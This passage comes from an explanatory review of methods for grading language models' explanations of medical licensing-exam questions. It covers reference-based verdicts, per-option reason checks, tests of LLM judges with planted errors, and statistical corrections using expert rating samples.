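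Even with two references, some sound explanations match neither. Medmarks defines a match as reasoning in line with at least one reference, and a mismatch as reasoning that contradicts or is incompatible with both. A third reason that is compatible with both references but appears in neither meets neither definition, yet the judge must still choose a label. A separate category solves this, like the "different but sound" one that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used when grading the reason for each option.

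The joint score also shares the main weakness of step coverage. An explanation can match the reference and then add the advice on penicillin, and the definition of a match doesn't clearly rule this out. CareQA, another benchmark in Medmarks, has better instructions for the judge. Under them, the judge separately checks whether the answer contains a critical error, such as a false claim or unsafe medical guidance. Missing information alone doesn't count as a critical error. A team can add this check to the joint score with little extra work.

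#### How well verdicts agree with experts

Lasik and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro decide whether answers to open-ended questions were correct, given the reference answer. They compared its decisions with those of six medical experts, who each assessed 200 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.649. If the model and the experts each accepted half of the answers, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 82% of them. The study's kappa is only for answers, and explanations are longer and give a judge more to misread.

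A judge can also be systematically too strict. In *HealMed* (2026), experts and a model judge rated how well the same responses agreed with the reference on a five-point scale. The judge's average was 0.62 points lower than the experts' in Chinese and 1.04 lower in Japanese, but almost the same in Thai. These differences are rough estimates, because there were only 15 questions per language. A high correlation with the experts doesn't rule out this problem, since a judge that took one point off every score would still correlate perfectly with them. This would not change the ranking of models tested in one language, but it could make a model look worse in Japanese than in Thai even if its responses were equally good.

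### Choosing a method for commentary written for students

| | Text similarity | Overall verdict with a reference | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of grading | 9 minutes for all five measures in MedThink-Bench, with no fees | One judgement per explanation | One judgement per step (52 minutes and $0.80 in MedThink-Bench) |
| Expert work needed | A reference explanation | A reference explanation, preferably with a second reason | A complete list of the necessary steps |
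| Tolerance of different wording | Low, somewhat higher for BERTScore | High | High |
| Tolerance of a different sound reason | Very low | Good if the judge has a category for it | Low, unless the expert listed that reason |
| Typical error | Rewards copied words and overlooks "not" | Favours overlap with the reference and misses errors elsewhere | Credits a step that the model later rejects and ignores false additions |

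When the reference is commentary that a doctor wrote for students, it is usually best to judge the model's explanation as a whole against it. All the methods are cheap enough that price hardly matters. The choice depends more on how much each method requires of the doctor's text, and counting steps requires the most.

The commentary on the breast lump, for example, has six sentences, and a program could treat each one as a step. A model that justified the ultrasound by the patient's age would then score 1/6, or 0.17, even though the annotators marked that reason as the explanation. The sentence on MRI is useful to a student but isn't needed to justify the ultrasound. Someone with medical knowledge would have to decide which sentences are necessary steps and add any steps that the doctor skipped because students would know them. The team would then be writing new references, as the MedThink-Bench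 experts did. This can be worthwhile for a small set of difficult questions, particularly if the team wants to know where a model's reasoning goes wrong.

A short reference can be enough for an overall verdict because the judge only has to decide whether the model's main reason agrees with the doctor's. Its instructions should require it to ignore exam tips and jokes, accept different but sound reasons as a separate category, and report dangerous statements whether or not the rest matches. The grades also depend on the choice of judge model and the wording of these instructions.

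A strong judge may also disagree with the commentary. Warner and colleagues noticed that some new models can correct poor reference answers, and describe this as both a benefit and a problem. When only one doctor has reviewed the commentary, this ability is mostly a benefit, provided the judge reports the disagreement instead of silently replacing the doctor's view with its own. A doctor can then check those questions and correct the reference for later models.

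Some commentaries, such as the psychiatry resident's, contain too little detail even for this method, because the judge would in effect be grading without a reference.

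## Checking the reason given for each option

An overall verdict on an explanation doesn't show which options the model misjudged. A model can explain the right option well but reject a wrong one for a false reason, which a student might then learn. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues therefore had four open models give a separate reason for every option. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged each reason by comparing it with what a doctor had written about the same option. The four models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, which is Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

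### One option, step by step

One question is about a 70-year-old with a week of worsening low back pain, a low-grade fever and a normal X-ray. The examinee must choose what to rule out first, and how. The correct option is to use an MRI scan to rule out a spinal infection. One wrong option is to use an X-ray to rule out ankylosing hyperostosis, a disease in which extra bone forms along the spine.

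The model reads the question in Spanish. For each option, it states whether this is the one to mark and gives a one-sentence clinical reason. It then gives its final answer and its confidence. The judge grades one reason at a time, with the model's verdict and the doctor's text about that option in front of it. In this case, the doctor wrote that hyperostosis would be visible on the X-ray. The judge has three labels to choose from:

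| Label | Meaning | Example of a reason for rejecting hyperostosis |
|---|---|---|
| Same | The doctor's key reason | It would have shown on the X-ray, which was normal. (invented) |
| Valid | A different reason that is correct and sufficient | It develops over years and doesn't cause a fever. (invented) |
| Wrong | A reason that is false, unsupported, irrelevant or too vague, or that argues for the wrong verdict | An X-ray isn't enough to diagnose it. (Qwen3-8B) |

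Qwen3-8B answered the question correctly, but the judge rightly labelled its reason "wrong", because doctors do diagnose hyperostosis from X-rays. The label also covers reasons that contain no false statement. For example, "This doesn't fit the patient" would probably get the same label because it is too vague.

The main measure, *right answer, wrong reason*, is the share of correctly answered questions on which the judge labelled the model's reason for rejecting at least one distractor as "wrong". It doesn't include the reason for choosing the correct option, so a model could explain the right answer poorly without being marked down. A team that copies the method should also report how the judge labelled the reason for the correct option.

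### Why the check works this way

The wording "the one to mark" avoids ambiguity in questions that ask for the false option, but a model can still overlook the "not" in a question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues gave eight recent models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Gemma-3-27B had the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 40%. Exam questions list the options, so these rates don't apply to them directly, but a team should still report results for negated questions separately.

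The researchers used only the 123 questions with commentary on at least two options. Since only one option can be correct, the doctor discussed at least one distractor for each question, but not necessarily all three. The judge skips any option the doctor didn't discuss, so it misses false reasons for rejecting that option.

The researchers also dropped the 15 questions on which the doctor disagreed with the official answer, because a model that chose that answer would have had to contradict the doctor's text. That left 108 questions.

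The "valid" label was essential because, without it, more than four out of five reasons about distractors would have failed, including many that the judge considered sound. Depending on the model, the judge labelled 14 to 18% of these reasons "same", 64 to 74% "valid" and 11 to 21% "wrong".

One limit of the method is that most of the reasons had no match in the doctor's text, so the grades depended heavily on the judge's own medical knowledge.

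### How often a right answer came with a wrong reason

The table gives the results for the 108 questions. The numbers of flagged answers and the last column follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Correct answers | Flagged for a wrong reason | Share flagged (95% interval) | Correct and not flagged, out of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 23 | 38% (27–51) | 37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 15 | 19% (12–29) | 64 |
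| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 11 | 15% (9–25) | 61 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 9 | 13% (7–24) | 58 |

Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, did worst. After correcting for multiple comparisons, its rate was significantly higher than those of the two Gemma models, and its difference from Qwen3-14B fell just short of significance. No other pair differed significantly.

Gemma-3-27B has the lowest rate, but the rate excludes questions that a model gets wrong, and Gemma got 41 wrong, so it isn't necessarily the best source of explanations. Qwen3-14B gave the most correct answers without a flagged reason, although the three larger models are close. The last column is more useful than the rate to someone choosing a model for students.

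Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues didn't detect a difference in how often the models with and without medical training rejected distractors for wrong reasons, but their data don't support their conclusion that the training had no effect. MedGemma's rate was 2 points higher than Gemma's, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points lower to 13 points higher. Medical training could easily have lowered the rate by a useful amount without the study detecting it.

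#### Confidence didn't reveal the bad reasons

Low confidence did not help to identify correct answers with a flagged reason, so a hospital could not rely on it to find bad explanations. The researchers also had each model give only the number of its chosen option, and used the probability it assigned to that number as its confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence differed by at most 0.02 between correct answers with a flagged reason and those without. The difference was statistically clear only for Qwen3-14B, which was slightly more confident when it had a flagged reason. The confidence that the models stated in their explanations didn't separate the two groups either.

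The same confidence measure helped somewhat to find wrong answers. Over 1,552 questions, a randomly chosen right answer from one of the three larger models had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. Sending low-confidence answers to a doctor would therefore catch some wrong answers, but wouldn't help to find right answers with bad explanations.

### From questions to single reasons

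A rate of 38% doesn't mean that 38% of the model's reasons were unsound. One bad reason is enough to flag a question, so the rate for questions is higher than the rate for single reasons. If each question has three graded distractors and errors are independent, then

share of questions flagged = 1 − (1 − share of reasons flagged)³

Under these assumptions, 13% of questions corresponds to about 4.5% of reasons, and 38% to about 15%. Some questions had fewer than three graded distractors, which changes the result:

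| Graded distractors per question | Reasons flagged, if 13% of questions are | Reasons flagged, if 38% of questions are | Questions flagged by mistake, if the judge rejects 5% of sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 38% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 21% | 10% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 15% | 14% |

None of these figures come from the study. They are illustrative calculations, and the assumption of independence is probably wrong, because a model that misunderstands a case is likely to give several bad reasons at once. In that case, the share of bad reasons is higher than the table suggests. If all three errors always occurred together, 13% of questions would mean 13% of reasons. (The 11 to 21% of reasons that the judge labelled "wrong" presumably include questions that the models got wrong, where they argued for a distractor.)

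In the last column, the rates for Gemma and MedGemma could consist largely of false alarms. If a model's reasons were all sound but the judge wrongly rejected one in twenty of them, it would still flag 14% of the model's correct answers with three graded distractors per question. That is about as many as it flagged for these two models.

Qwen3-8B's rate is too high for the judge's mistakes alone to explain. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of sound reasons and caught every unsound one, about 28% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers would still contain an unsound reason. The published intervals don't account for the judge's mistakes, since they only show how much the rates might change with a different set of questions.

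### Nobody has checked the judge

No physician has rated the judge's grading, but Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found a mistake in it, on a question about a patient with advanced kidney disease caused by diabetes. One distractor claims that the patient is unlikely to lose more than 500 mg of protein a day in the urine. Gemma rejected it because such a loss *is* likely at this stage, which is also the doctor's reason. The judge labelled this "wrong", and did the same to two of the other three models. It seems to have misread the double negative, in which the model rejects a statement that something is unlikely.

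With only 60 to 79 correct answers per model, each false alarm of this kind can add 1.3 to 1.7 points to a model's rate. The researchers say these misreadings inflate every model's rate. But a judge can also miss bad reasons, which lowers the rate. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to support a right answer with a deliberately wrong reason and later to judge what they had written. Agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although some failures may come from models that failed to write a wrong reason. The true rates in the Spanish study could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

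The judge flagged 58 correct answers across the four models. A doctor who spent two minutes on each could find out in about two hours how many of the flags are false alarms. Finding the errors that the judge missed would also require checking a sample of the answers it accepted.

The researchers also suggest using ratings that already exist. In *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions* (Madrid-García, Rosales-Rosado and colleagues, 2023), six rheumatologists rated ChatGPT's and GPT-4's reasoning on 143 MIR questions from 1 to 5. These ratings are a poor fit for testing a judge that grades single options, because each score applies to a whole answer and a 3 can mean either a wrong answer with acceptable reasoning or a right answer with poor reasoning. The rheumatologists also disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance,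 was 0.62 for ChatGPT but only 0.23 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is low partly because nearly all of GPT-4's scores were high, which left little variation to agree on.

The researchers mention other limits. They used one prompt, in Spanish, and had the models answer directly, without the longer reasoning that many current models do first. All the graded questions come from exams that were public before the models' release. The models are also far from the strongest available. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models of 2025 got 95.6 to 97.2% of the questions right on Japanese medical licensing exams. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) lists ten MIR questions that its main models got wrong with the highest confidence, and both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna answered all ten correctly. A team can use the same procedure on models like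 these, but will probably get different rates.

### Asking for reasons changed the answers

On the same 108 questions, all four models did worse when they had to explain every option than when they gave only a number. Three of them lost 4 or 5 questions (4 or 5 percentage points), which could be chance for any one model. Gemma-3-27B's score fell from 0.77 to 0.62, a net loss of 16 questions.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) saw a similar drop in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, which tested a smaller MedGemma on 4,183 questions from Indian entrance exams. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the model's accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%, turning 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly named atropine as the antidote but then kept going and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. The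 researchers limited replies to 256 tokens and counted unreadable answers as wrong, so part of the drop may come from replies that were cut off.

Asking for reasoning may lower stronger models' scores less. In *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025), it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on multiple-choice questions by 19.8 points, but the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 0.6.

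The format of the MIR task could also contribute to Gemma's drop. The model must judge the first option before writing anything about the others, and most of its reply argues against options. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) found that older models did worse at reasoning towards the wrong options and eliminating them than at looking for the right one. Nobody has tested whether this explains the drop.

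Whatever the cause, the graded explanations accompany somewhat different answers from those the models give without explaining. A team should report accuracy both with and without explanations. It could also ask for the reasons after the model has answered, which would protect the accuracy score, but the model might then justify its earlier answer even if it was wrong.

### What doctors noticed in an earlier study

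Two years earlier, doctors had graded the reasons behind a model's correct answers. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to write three separate sections, describing the image, recalling the relevant medical knowledge and reasoning to an answer. Nine physicians graded the sections as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the journal's explanation as a reference. Each question went to one physician in the relevant specialty.

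GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians did without looking anything up (77.8%). But 35.5% of its correct answers had a flaw in at least one section. The 95% interval for that share is roughly 29 to 43%, based on about 169 correct answers.

| Section | Correct answers with a flaw in it |
|---|---|
| Description of the image | 27.2% |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% |
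| Reasoning | 12.4% |

The 35.5% isn't directly comparable with the 13 to 38% in the Spanish study. Most of GPT-4V's flaws concerned images, and the Spanish study graded only text. The physicians also judged the whole explanation, not just the reasons against distractors. If flaws in image descriptions are excluded, between 12 and 21% of GPT-4V's correct answers had a flaw, depending on how often the other two kinds of flaw occurred together.

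The physicians could check more than the judge in the Spanish study could. They compared the model's description with the picture and found, for example, that GPT-4V had counted three CT images where there were two. They could also object to omissions. In a question about abnormal pupils, GPT-4V gave no sound reason for excluding a condition that causes the same sign. The Spanish judge could detect a gap like this only if the doctor had written about that option. Because it graded each reason separately, it also couldn't detect contradictions between a model's reasons for different options.

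Experts also make grading errors. A second physician graded 34 of the cases, and agreement with the first, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.47 for the image descriptions to 0.70 for the reasoning. Physicians who answered more of the questions correctly tended to find more flaws. This may partly reflect differences between specialties, but it suggests that graders who know less medicine overlook more mistakes, which could also be true of model judges.

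Newer models have improved a lot on images, but the problem remains. In late 2025, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, had four models answer questions from that exam. Two radiologists rated the answers to 94 of the questions without knowing which model had written each answer. They gave low marks for image description to 34 of GPT-5.1's answers, 27 of Claude Opus 4.5's and 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's.

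In one case, a pregnant woman had an ovarian cyst with a nodule in its wall that looked like cancer. All four models correctly chose a benign cyst, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule. An option-by-option judge could easily have accepted their reasons for rejecting cancer as "valid", even though those reasons left out the finding that made cancer plausible.

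## Checking the automatic grader

A team can find many of a model judge's errors cheaply before asking a doctor to read anything.

### Five checks that need no expert

The table lists the checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive, using the breast lump question as an example. Each check needs only a few extra runs of the judge, which cost very little.

| Check | Example | What should happen |
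|---|---|---|
| Grade a blank answer | An empty text | No credit |
| Grade the reference itself | The doctor's sentence about patients under 35 | Full credit |
| Plant a known error | "Ultrasound, because her grandmother had breast cancer" | The judge rejects the reason |
| Reword the judge's instructions | "Is this reason sound?" becomes "Would a doctor accept this reason?" | Scores hardly change |
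| Change the judge | A model from another company grades the same texts | Scores hardly change |

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, checked automatic grading with blank and official answers to 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of these six configurations then graded all the answers, a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers three times, producing 3,456 grades. The blank sheet always scored 0. The official answers, which exist for 16 of the questions, averaged 0.990 out of 1. Only three of their 288 grades were below 0.9. All three were zeros, and in each case the same configuration gave the same answer full marks the other two times.

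These two checks mainly catch breakdowns, such as a program that reads the score from the wrong line. Harder versions are more informative. The team can replace the blank answer with fluent text that gives no reason, such as "This is the most appropriate option given the clinical picture", or with a sound explanation of a different question. It can also submit a rephrased version of the reference, because a judge that only matches words would accept the original.

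### Planting errors

Planted errors are a much harder test for a grader when the final answer is right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took maths problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning without changing the answer. They left out a premise or a step, shuffled the steps, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3. They had six graded examples but no reference solution.

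Every model graded at least 90% of the solutions correctly when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong, but the share fell to between 25% (OpenAI's o1) and 83% (Claude Fable 5) when the answer was right and the reasoning was wrong. One circular solution derived the number of trucks in a collection from an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks on the grounds that it also contained enough correct reasoning.

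A correct final answer seems to mislead judges. Sun and colleagues changed only the final number in flawed solutions that four open models had accepted. Depending on the model, this reversed the verdict in 50.5 to 87.3% of cases. A team should therefore plant its errors in explanations that lead to the right option. It also needs some sound explanations in unfamiliar wording, since a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

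Some of these failures are less serious than others. The models had particular trouble with missing steps, which a reader can often fill in, and people were also close to chance on those. Omissions are just as ambiguous in exam explanations, so the team has to decide in advance whether they count as errors and tell the judge. Clearer tests use false facts, such as the claim that pulmonary fibrosis doesn't usually occur with clubbing, or dangerous advice, such as treating *Staphylococcus aureus* with penicillin alone.

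In the test by Mancoridis and Hitzig, models judged their own deliberately wrong reasons, and results varied widely between models. GPT-4o agreed with itself perfectly (1.00), while GPT-5 did no better than chance (−0.05). Deliberately incomplete reasons were harder, and the ten models averaged −0.08 on them. These scores only measure whether a model agrees with itself, so they don't identify the best judge. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes in a collection that clinicians had validated.

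### Rewording the instructions and changing the judge

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade one model's explanations with five versions of the instructions. The average score ranged from 0.538 to 0.567. That range is larger than the 0.01 gap between the models in second and third place on MedThink-Bench, so the grader needs the same instructions for every model in a comparison.

The choice of judge mattered much more. For the same explanations, seven larger judges gave average scores between 0.522 and 0.553, while three small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) gave averages between 0.704 and 0.891. The largest gap between two judges was 0.37, which is more than the 0.29 gap between the best and worst of the twelve models in the benchmark.

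In the Taiwanese study, by contrast, the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. The judge explained 0.2% of the variance in scores, and the answer being graded explained 95.6%. The rest came from judges being stricter or more lenient on particular answers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper judges.

#### What the intraclass correlation measures

Lin measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the judges. A value of 1 means it makes no difference who grades, and a value of 0 means the scores can't be used to tell which answers are better.

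The result depends on how much the answers differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.25 and that differences between judges add one of 0.08. The intraclass correlation is then

0.25² / (0.25² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.91

If the answers are nearly equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same judges get an intraclass correlation of only 0.28, although they are just as careful. Six of the Taiwanese questions, mostly writing tasks without published marking criteria, showed a similar pattern. Their intraclass correlation was only 0.466, even though the judges' scores differed no more than on most other questions. A report should therefore also state how much two judges' scores for the same answer typically differ.

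To find out which part of the marking guidance mattered, Lin removed it in stages from twelve questions.

| What the judge received | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer alone | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

When the judges had no guidance, their scores also rose by 0.074. They could still tell good answers from bad ones on a maths question and a civics question they could work out themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank by about two thirds.

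This is encouraging for a team that has a doctor's commentary but no detailed marking scheme. However, only five of the twelve questions clearly separated the answers, and three of the twelve had no official answer.

#### Why agreement doesn't show that judges are right

Judges can agree because they make the same mistake. If six judges all misread a double negative, as the judge in the Spanish study apparently did, they would agree and all be wrong. This risk is realistic because earlier studies that Mancoridis and Hitzig cite found that leading models often make the same errors.

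The study shows that its judges were nearly interchangeable and marked blank and perfect answers correctly. But no human marked the Taiwanese answers, so the study can't show whether an examiner would have given the same marks to the answers in between, which a benchmark has to tell apart.

### Where judges disagree with doctors

Lasik and colleagues found that, on the Polish exam answers, the doctors agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.921) than with the judge (0.649). The first figure comes from a small set of control questions and excludes one outlier. The judge accepted 270 of 743 answers, and the doctors accepted 220.

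If the judge's kappa covers all 743 answers, these totals imply that the judge accepted about 83 answers that the doctors rejected and rejected about 33 that they accepted. It would then have rejected about 84% of the wrong answers and accepted about 85% of the right ones. Some of the disagreements concerned misspelt or invented Polish terms, and others concerned a reasonable reading of the question that the official answer didn't cover, so not all of them were medical mistakes by the judge.

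*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) found much larger problems. Two physicians and two senior medical interns rated what two models wrote about rare cases. The researchers then gave four judges 142 outputs with very low ratings, each with its case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis.

GPT-4o-mini still approved 47.9% of them. Two general judges with 8 billion parameters approved 56.7% and 88.7%, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, approved all 138 for which it returned a valid score. In one case, the model being graded mentioned signs of a blockage at the outlet of the stomach in its reasoning, but its final answer was a blockage in the duodenum, the next part of the gut. The automatic judges gave this diagnosis full credit, although the experts gave it none.

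#### Why the studies reach different results

| Study | What the judges graded | Reference they received | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | All answers to 24 exam questions | Official answer and criteria, where published | Other judges |
| Zhou and colleagues | All explanations of 500 questions | An expert's reasoning, one step at a time | Experts counting steps |
| Lasik and colleagues | Open-ended exam answers | Official answer | Doctors |
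| Ajmal M. and colleagues | Only outputs that experts had failed | Correct diagnosis | Physicians and interns |
| Sun and colleagues | Maths solutions, many with planted flaws | None | The known flaws |

GPT-4o-mini approved almost half of the failures in CLExEval, where it had to rate a long, fluent text as a whole and was given the correct diagnosis but not an expert's reasoning. Its scores followed the experts' closely in MedThink-Bench, where it only had to judge whether an explanation supported one particular step.

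A judge's rate of agreement with experts also depends on the mix of good and bad texts. Suppose 10% of a model's explanations are unsound, and a judge approves half of these but makes no other mistakes. It would agree with the experts 95% of the time, yet approve 50% of the texts in a set that contains only failures, like CLExEval's. Such a set can't be used to measure how many good explanations a judge would reject. In the Taiwanese study, the six sets of answers averaged between 0.79 and 0.93, so serious errors were probably rare.

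The cheap judges in the Taiwanese study were recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their success doesn't justify using an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, even though it is also cheap.

The most important difference for exam commentary is how far the judge can rely on the reference. A judge with an official answer can compare two texts, whereas the judges in the maths study had no reference and had to find the flaw themselves. A judge with a doctor's commentary can also compare texts when the model gives the doctor's reason. When the model gives a different reason, as most did in the Spanish study, the judge has to find any flaw itself, which is harder. Good results when the reasons match are therefore weak evidence that the judge can grade reasons that differ from the doctor's.

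### Criteria written by people and by models

When a commentary is too short to grade against, a team might ask a model to write the missing criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench* on 1,147 pairs of answers to general requests, including chat, coding and science. Judges chose the better answer in each pair without criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, or with yes-or-no criteria that human experts had written without seeing the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven judges.

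| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with their own. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or looked more professional. Such pairs also explain how a judge can score below the 50% expected from guessing.

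Generating more criteria didn't help. In one example, a user asked what savings of "120000 for 30 year" would bring but gave no interest rate. The human-written criteria required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% won.

Detailed criteria made no measurable difference in the Taiwanese study because the judges already had the official answer. Most requests in *RubricBench* are too open-ended to have an answer key, so the criteria have to list what a good answer needs. If a commentary lacks a reason for or against an option, a doctor should write one or at least check a model's draft.

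Even with human criteria, the judges chose the wrong answer at least 15% of the time. Sometimes a judge marked an answer as failing an essential requirement and then chose it anyway. A team can prevent this by having the judge report a separate result for each criterion and using a program to reject any explanation that fails an essential one.

### Using a small expert sample

The checks that take little work can show that a judge is bad, but not what share of a model's reasons are unsound. Reporting such a rate, like the 13 to 38% in the Spanish study, requires an expert to read a sample. This matters most when models often give reasons that the commentary doesn't mention.

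The doctor should rate randomly chosen explanations without seeing the judge's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's *catch rate* (the share of bad reasons it flags) and its *pass rate* (the share of good reasons it accepts). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these to correct the measured rate with a formula from medical screening:

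true rate = (flagged rate + pass rate − 1) / (catch rate + pass rate − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 25% of a model's reasons, catches 80% of the bad ones and passes 90% of the good ones. The estimate is

(0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.70 ≈ 0.21

Out of 1,000 reasons, about 214 would be bad. The judge would flag 171 of these and miss 43. It would also flag 79 of the 786 good ones, for a total of 250 flags. The corrected rate is close to the measured one only because the two kinds of error largely cancel. With the same catch and pass rates, a measured rate of 13% would be corrected to 4%, and a measured rate of 38% to 40%.

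#### Fifty ratings or two hundred

The catch and pass rates are themselves estimates. A random sample of 50 would contain only about 11 bad reasons, so a single one more or fewer that the judge catches changes the catch rate by nine points. If the judge grades 1,000 reasons and a doctor rates a separate sample of 50, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/1000 + 0.21² × 0.8 × 0.2/11 + 0.79² × 0.9 × 0.1/39) / 0.70 ≈ 0.13

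The three terms under the root are the uncertainties in the flagged rate, the catch rate and the pass rate. Having the judge grade more reasons reduces only the first, a limit that *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out. Even grading an unlimited number would lower the margin only from 13.4 to 12.8 points. The table compares this correction with two other ways to use the doctor's ratings.

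| Method | Margin with 50 ratings | Margin with 200 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the judge's rate | 13.4 points | 7.5 points |
| Use the doctor's ratings alone | 11.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Adjust the doctor's ratings using the judge | 8.7 points | 4.5 points |

In this example, ignoring the judge gives a more precise result than correcting its rate. Lee and colleagues show that the correction does better only when the judge is accurate enough, which here means catch and pass rates that are both about 89% or higher. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough for the correction to do better.

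The last method in the table starts from the doctor's result and uses the judge to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the doctor finds 20% of the sampled reasons unsound, and the judge flags 30% of that sample but only 25% of the 1,000 other reasons. The sample is then probably a little worse than average, so the adjusted estimate is 0.20 + 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.30), or 17%. The weight, here 0.6, depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the doctor's, and is near 0 for a poor judge.

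The experts in MedThink-Bench may have needed 7.4 minutes per explanation. At that rate, a doctor would take about 6 hours to rate 50 explanations and about 25 hours to rate 200. All three methods treat the doctor's ratings as correct, so a second doctor should rate at least part of the sample.

#### Reusing the sample for another model

The correction formula lets a team reuse the catch and pass rates for a new model without asking a doctor again, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new model's explanations.

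*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which the judge, Mistral Large, ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same catch and pass rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49 points).

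The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's catch rate plus its pass rate, minus 1, was 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen and 0.70 in the example above. The result is 0 for a judge that guesses or approves everything. The formula divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any mismatch. Adjusting the scores with a separate expert sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

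A team comparing models should therefore have a doctor rate some explanations from each. If the judge's error rates are similar across the models, reusing those rates for closely related models is easier to justify.

### What to publish about the grader

The table gives a minimum for a benchmark report. Several items come from Fiedler's checklist.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, settings, full instructions, and everything the judge saw |
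| Checks without experts | Scores for blank, reference and planted answers and for the sound controls, and the range across reworded instructions and other judges |
| Expert sample | Number of explanations from each model, how the team chose them, who rated them, whether the raters saw the judge's labels, and how often two raters agreed |
| Judge's errors | For each model, the numbers of bad reasons caught and missed and of good reasons passed and wrongly flagged |
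| Result | The uncorrected rate, the corrected rate, the method, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the expert sample |
| Individual grades | Every explanation with the judge's label and, where there is one, the expert's |

A team should choose its correction method before seeing the results, because the methods can give very different estimates when the judge is weak. If the team can't afford an expert sample, it can still publish the other items, but it should describe its result as the share of reasons the judge flagged, not the share that are unsound.

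## What the scores show about a model's reasoning

A developer whose model scores well on exam explanations might claim that the model can recognise an expert's explanation, that it can write one experts would accept, that its answers come from the reasons it gives, or that it will reason as well on new cases. Each claim is stronger than the last, and a score that supports one may be no evidence for the next.

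### Recognising an expert's explanation

Span selection tests whether a model can find the expert's reason in the commentary, which is a test of reading because the reasoning is already written there. In the question about the breast lump, the woman is 30, and the commentary states that doctors start with ultrasound in patients under 35. A model can pick that sentence by comparing the two ages, without knowing what an ultrasound shows or why age matters.

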